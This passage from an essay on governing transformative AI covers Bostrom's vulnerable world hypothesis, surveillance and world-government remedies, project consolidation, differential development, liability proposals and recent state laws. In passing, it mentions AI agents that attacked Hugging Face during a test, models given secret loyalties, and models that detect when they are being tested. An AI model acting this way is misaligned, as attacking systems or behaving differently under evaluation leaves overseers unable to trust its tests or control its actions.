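| 2a | A few powerful actors have an incentive to cause or risk mass destruction | A nuclear war that favours whoever strikes first | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain from acts that each do slight harm | Global warming several times worse than ours | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
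| 0 | A technology that seems worth using destroys civilization by accident | A physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter | More careful study beforehand |

AI could create more than one of Bostrom's types of vulnerability. A model that could guide almost anyone through making a deadly pathogen would be a type-1 vulnerability if everyone could download it. Bostrom classes a race to superintelligence as type 2a, because the leader might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless competitor.

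### Bostrom's two remedies

Bostrom considers several ways out and finds most of them inadequate. Giving up technological development in general seems hopeless to him because, on his broad definition of technology, almost everyone in the world would have to stop inventing. Even success would be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. He does not say the same about giving up particular technologies, and he would discourage work on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs. A ban on superintelligence would also target a particular technology, so his argument doesn't show that such a ban is hopeless.

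Changing people's motives would do little to reduce type-1 dangers. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could be anything from one to a million, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, and the chance of that is about 5%. Bostrom himself estimates that the risk would fall by 5–10%.

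This leaves two general remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs analyse the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. The other is global governance strong enough to make every state comply, because a single state that failed to police its laboratories could endanger the rest. Bostrom notes that such governance might even come from one superpower dominating the others.

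Both remedies would give enormous power to whoever ran them. The operators of the panopticon could find every dissident, and a world government with a bad ideology would have no rivals to show a better way. Bostrom acknowledges this, calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", and does not claim that the remedies are desirable overall. To limit abuse, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system can operate. But he warns that building it would take years, while a dangerous discovery might come with only days or hours of warning. A society that wanted the system ready in time would have to accept the risk of tyranny before it knew whether the danger the system guards against was real.

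### Criticisms of the hypothesis

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but points out that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. The Technological Completion Conjecture has the same weakness. He proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable, even in the default condition. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it.

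He also stresses that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire does less harm in a city with fire brigades and fire-resistant materials. He contrasts this with an imagined planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and the first chemist to make oxygen and a spark might burn the whole surface. He has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it.

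Defenders of rapid progress argue that technology also supplies antidotes, such as vaccines and better masks, so faster progress might shorten the time between a danger and its antidote. This works only if an antidote exists and people can deploy it in time. A pathogen could spread around the world in weeks, whereas vaccines for COVID-19 took most of a year even with an exceptional effort.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating invention as a blind draw. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map their dependencies and locate many of the dangerous ones in advance. Such a map would be useful, but a good public one would also help the apocalyptic residual find the most dangerous technologies.

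He also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people Bostrom's policing is supposed to stop. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites aliens to conquer the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, but if the effect is large, oppressive surveillance would produce more of the attackers it was meant to catch.

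A world state could also cause the devastation itself. The Khmer Rouge government was responsible for the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's people in less than four years. A world government that did the same would exceed Bostrom's 15% threshold without any new technology.

Nielsen asks whether better design could reduce this danger. He imagines "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems have little outside oversight, because that leaves much room for improvement. But a later government could still replace the system, however strong the guarantees about its design. Nielsen himself is uneasy that technical solutions of every kind give more power to the people who build technology.

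### One project or many

Suppose the leading countries could merge all frontier AI development into one international project and forbid everyone else to compete with it. The alternative is that ten developers carry on separately.

| Risk | One international project | Ten competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Low, unless someone steals the model | High, because attackers can choose the least careful developer |
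| Racing | Low, unless a capable country stays outside | High, because a developer that waits may lose its lead |
| Tyranny | High if one faction captures the project | Lower, unless one developer pulls far ahead |

Suppose, for illustration, that each project has an independent 3% chance per decade of causing a catastrophe through misuse or haste. With ten projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 26%, compared with 3% for a single project. If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, merging the ten projects into one is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of tyranny by less than about 23 percentage points. If tyranny is twice as bad, for instance because AI police could make it permanent, the limit falls to about 12 points.

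Going from ten developers to three lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 9%. This achieves three-quarters of the reduction from going to one, and it leaves each developer with two rivals who could expose or resist an attempt to seize power. The benefit may be larger, since developers with fewer competitors usually have less reason to cut their precautions. It would be smaller if the three belonged to hostile governments, each determined to win.

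Countries would also have to trust the single project before they joined it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. A country that is behind in AI could raise the same objection to a project led by the countries ahead of it.

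Sharing the use of AI without sharing the models would ease the conflict between central control and wide access. Bostrom suggests something similar for biology, where a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that the machines that make it need not be sold to anybody who wants one. People could likewise use AI on a provider's computers, and the provider could block dangerous requests. That would spread many of the benefits while leaving few places to guard. But the provider could still cut off its opponents or give its models secret loyalties, and the arrangement would fail once somebody released an equally capable model for anyone to download.

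Banning the most dangerous systems would avoid the choice, but perhaps only temporarily. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large data centres, which would hardly threaten anyone's privacy. If better algorithms eventually let people train the same systems on home computers, enforcing the ban would require something close to Bostrom's panopticon.

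## What institutions can decide if the capability will arrive anyway

Even if someone will obtain transformative AI no matter what anyone decides now, legislatures, courts, companies and voters could still influence which inventions come first, whether AI systems assist or replace workers, where the law allows AI to be used, and who receives the income from it.

### The order of inventions

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He argues that this is compatible with plausible forms of determinism, because even if people are bound to develop everything they can, the timing of each technology and the kind of society it arrives in still matter.

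Suppose that AI able to break into most computers will arrive in eight years, and the tools to secure those computers in ten. If each unprotected year carries a 10% chance of a disastrous attack, the total risk is 19%. Delaying the first technology by a year and speeding up the second by a year would remove that risk, although both would still arrive.

If the order of invention were fixed, as Barnett and colleagues describe, there would be little scope to apply the principle. But they also accept that barriers can delay a technology, and a barrier that delays one technology and not another changes their order. Some sequences are fixed, since nobody can make a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Drago replies that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. He is right about many protective technologies, though in computer security a program that finds flaws for a defender will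 usually find them for an attacker too.

The principle also requires some idea of which technologies are dangerous. Bostrom thinks some cases are fairly obvious. He would speed up the monitoring of disease outbreaks and the detection of secret weapons programmes, but would hesitate to speed up work on machines that make DNA. He admits that the principle cannot solve a problem where defence stays much harder than attack, because extra time helps only if protection eventually comes.

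Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, calls his version d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants people to build technologies that favour defence without giving a central authority more power. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months because buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and about 60% of people voluntarily wear a mask or stay at home when the devices tell them to. He thinks the two aims support each other, since free societies do best where defence is easy, and people tend to end up under whoever is strongest where attack is easy.

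AI safety researchers made the criticism that Buterin found most compelling. They argued that if superintelligence is only about six years away, there is no time to build all these defences, and somebody must also slow the dangerous work. He largely accepts this and would start with liability rules. If those proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

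### How subsidies changed the cost of solar power

Renewable energy is Drago's main evidence that people can steer technology in practice. For decades, solar panels were too expensive for much besides satellites and remote sites. Governments worried about oil supplies, and later about the climate, paid for them anyway. A German law of 2000, for example, guaranteed the owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. As manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, costs fell.

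Economists call this pattern a learning curve. Cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose solar power costs twice as much as coal power and each doubling cuts its cost by 20%. After n doublings, solar costs 0.8^n of what it did at the start, so it becomes cheaper than coal after slightly more than three doublings. Cumulative production is then about nine times its starting level, and buyers will choose solar without a subsidy, so a temporary policy that raises production to that level can have a permanent effect.

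The cost of large solar plants actually fell further, by 89% between 2010 and 2025, according to SolarQuarter (2026), largely because manufacturing expanded so fast, particularly in China. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) puts the average cost of electricity from new solar plants at $44 per megawatt-hour. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened that year cost less than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. The cost of batteries, which store solar power for the evening, fell by 93% between 2010 and 2024. IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* attributes this fall to larger-scale manufacturing, better materials and improved production methods.

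The world generated 256 terawatt-hours of solar electricity in 2015 and 2,778 in 2025, about 9% of all electricity that year, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). Renewables together supplied 33.8% in 2025 and overtook coal, at 33.0%. Drago writes that renewables supply close to half, which is too high, and the 33.8% includes hydropower, which is much older than any climate policy.

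Barnett and colleagues regard energy as an easy case, because other sources can replace nuclear power at a similar cost. Drago answers that renewables were not a substitute for fossil fuels until people decided to make them one. That is a good answer, and it suggests that today's substitutes are a poor guide to what determined policymakers could achieve.

The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. First, buyers can't tell solar electricity from coal electricity, so they choose on price, whereas an assisted worker and an autonomous agent are different products. Second, renewables have mostly met new demand instead of replacing old plants, and coal generation fell by only 0.6% in 2025. Partial success still helps the climate, but it would help much less with AI if one uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe.

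### Assisting workers or replacing them

Drago thinks the AI equivalent of solar power would be systems that make people more productive without replacing them. Barnett and colleagues think such systems will lose to systems that replace people. They compare giving a cleaner better tools with building a robot that does the whole job. With better tools, every room still needs a cleaner, but a manufacturer can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

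For example, if a cleaner earns $20 an hour and a robot that does the same work costs $4 an hour, the cleaner must work five times as fast to compete, even with free tools. If the robot's cost later falls to $1, the cleaner must work twenty times as fast. No tool can keep a worker competitive with a machine whose cost keeps falling, unless the worker contributes something the machine cannot.

Drago accepts that assistance may not stay cheaper than automation at every task forever, but he argues that it has an early advantage. Assistants have more potential customers, and individuals buy faster than large companies, so the makers of assistants should learn faster and cut costs sooner. People who fear for their jobs will also pay for whatever keeps them employable. He proposes models that learn one person's knowledge and serve only that person, cheap models that small groups can run on their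 own computers, and narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He wants developers to start now, while ordinary people still have wages to spend. His own company builds the personal models, so he has a commercial interest in his forecast, as the founders of Mechanize do in theirs.

Part of this argument is out of date. In October 2025 Drago cited predictions of "stumbling agents", but that description no longer fits the best agents. The learning curve may not favour assistants over agents either, because companies build both on the same models, and chatbot subscriptions help pay for new agents. Sales of solar panels gave coal plants no comparable benefit. Chess is also a discouraging precedent. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but people now add almost nothing at the highest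 level.

Laws can require human involvement in work that software could do alone. If a statute requires a doctor's signature on a prescription, hospitals need doctors however good the software is. Such rules cost money, but countries already pay for some of them. Many countries keep juries, for example, even though they are slower than judges sitting alone, because they want citizens to take part in the verdict.

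### Limiting a combination of abilities

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different limit. He rejects the premise that the most powerful AI must come, and in Keep The Future Human's *The choice before us* he calls it "a choice masquerading as fate". But much of his proposal concerns the form AI takes, so it would still matter even if he were wrong.

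Keep The Future Human's *Executive summary* distinguishes autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre thinks the greatest dangers come from systems that have all three to a high degree. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A system that answers hard questions on any subject is much safer if it cannot act, and a personal assistant can be general and autonomous if its abilities are modest. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. Aguirre accepts that cures for all diseases would take longer and that this is a real drawback.

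*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes enforcing the line largely through liability. Normally an injured person has to show that a company was careless. For a system with all three properties, those responsible would have to pay for any harm however careful they had been, each of them could owe the full amount, and some individuals could face criminal charges. Courts already apply similar rules to explosives and other very hazardous materials. A company could avoid the harsher rules by showing that its system lacked one of the properties or kept that property within safe limits. Aguirre would also cap the total computation behind any AI output, initially at 10^27 operations.

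Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to police. A short program can turn a passive model into an agent by feeding its answers back to it and connecting it to other software. Aguirre notes that developers can do this, so a company could sell a passive model and let its customers add the rest. The cap is also loose, since most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fall far below it, and Aguirre concedes that better algorithms could make such limits irrelevant. The best agents already combine the three properties to a considerable degree, so a strict rule would now have to take products away from people who use them.

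Liability is more promising, but it deters companies only up to the value of what they own. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $5 billion. Criminal charges and court orders to halt dangerous work, both of which Aguirre wants, would partly close that gap. The limit he proposes could probably be enforced for products that companies sell openly. Enforcement would be much weaker inside laboratories, where the attack on Hugging Face began, and weaker still for military projects.

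Buterin prefers to put liability first on users, because they decide what an AI system does. He thinks this would encourage developers to build systems that respond closely to users instead of acting alone. Since many users could not pay for a disaster, he would also accept liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as a service. He also makes the more unusual suggestion that owners be liable if an AI system takes over their equipment while causing a catastrophe. This would give owners a reason to secure their equipment, but it could also make a victim of hacking pay for another company's recklessness.

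### How fast AI spreads and who gains

How urgent all this is depends on how quickly people put new AI to use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect this to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the slow work of reorganizing companies and laws around those products. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to abandon layouts designed around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, though it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

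The evidence from 2026 is mixed. More than a billion people use AI, which is extremely fast adoption by the standard of electricity. Employment has changed more slowly. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found 5.3% fewer call-centre workers than at the peak in December 2023, although chatbots suit this work unusually well. In the Philippines the industry association reported about 60,000 new jobs in call centres and related firms in 2025, according to The Straits Times (November 2026), in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

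Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem right so far about most workplaces, and governments probably have some years to prepare for job losses. But slow adoption is little protection against a system that does harm before anyone adopts it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test. Adoption could also speed up if AI systems learn to do the reorganizing themselves.

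Even when a technology spreads, most people may not benefit for a long time. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) point out that British workers' real wages barely rose during the first decades of industrialization, while many people worked longer hours in worse conditions. Wages grew strongly only later in the nineteenth century. By then, new industries such as railways were creating jobs as well as destroying them, and workers had begun to win the vote, legal trade unions and limits on factory hours. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that the public shares in the gains when machines make workers more useful and workers have the power to demand a share. They would use taxes and subsidies to favour such machines, and they cite renewable energy as evidence that such policies can work.

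The history of institutions is the best reason to think they matter even when a technology is certain to arrive, as the steam engine was in Britain. But factory owners needed workers, who could therefore strike, and people would lose that power if AI could do every job. For this reason, Keep The Future Human suggests that governments invest some of their tax revenue from AI companies in a fund that holds the companies' shares and pays dividends to the public. Such a fund is easier to set up while voters still have other sources of power.

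### Deciding before the effects are known

Acting early has its own drawback, because nobody yet knows which rules will be needed. In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge (1980) described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are clear, industries and habits depend on it and change is hard. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and doctors warned against it almost at once, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars did not stop until 2021.

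Adopting a safeguard before it is known to be necessary can be cheaper than waiting. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion now or $10 billion in five years, once companies have built their products without it. If there is a 20% chance it will prove necessary, waiting has an expected cost of $2 billion, even before counting any harm in the meantime. Acting now is cheaper whenever the chance is above 10%. With AI, some choices also cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model that anyone can copy.

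Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose faults they could discover early and correct cheaply, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice makes the vague demand that humanity be "wise" about AI somewhat more concrete. Wisdom would include serious tests for harm before a system is in wide use, somebody to notice mistakes and somebody with the authority to correct them, and public consent given through a body that could have refused.

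A small experiment in Utah does fairly well by these standards. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes an AI system that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. If the system proves unreliable, the state will probably find out while few people are using it. However, acne is an easy place to start because mistakes in treating it are seldom grave.

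### Rules for the developers

The rules for frontier developers deal with much larger dangers but are mostly weaker. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares the two laws in a table that also covers the White House accord of September 2026 and the Paris Call of November.

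| Arrangement | Foresight | Correction | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Companies must publish safety frameworks | Incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Elected legislature |
| RAISE Act | Companies must publish safety frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Elected legislature |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | Voluntary | President and companies |
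| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Shared alerts about serious incidents, no deadlines | Six governments and ten companies |

The two state laws are the strongest of the four because companies cannot withdraw from them, but they mainly produce information. Each company writes its own safety framework, and neither law requires official approval before a model is released. A report within 72 hours helps officials learn from an incident but will often come too late to stop it. In New York, the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which the main duties begin, and a far smaller share of the leading companies' revenue.

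Buterin identified another weakness in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin called this threshold "overfitted" to its time, because the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million and developers began to use more of their computing power to run models. SB 53 instead uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's new models fall below it. But the law also requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year.

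Under the accord, the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring outside auditors, so the auditors may begin work before anyone has decided what they should require. The accord may still achieve more than the Paris Call, which Google and Meta did not sign. None of the four gives the public a direct say in whether a company should build a particular system. Illinois has gone further on verification and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, but only from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

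### Whether institutions can keep up

That date supports the most serious objection to relying on institutions, that they may adapt too slowly. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a computing threshold that was sensible when proposed would be about 500 times too high when it took effect.

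Governments can act quickly. California passed SB 53 within a year of the veto of SB 1047, and the Commerce Department used existing powers to withdraw two of Anthropic's models in June. Liability law also adapts better than thresholds do, because courts can apply existing principles to new technology. But courts usually act after harm has occurred, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic.

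Legislators could save time by deciding in advance which restrictions should apply if a model shows a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. The restrictions would then take effect without a new vote. Legislators could also let an agency revise the thresholds, though this would give officials more power with less debate. Either method depends on tests that companies cannot choose and that models cannot detect. At present, models can often detect that they are being tested.
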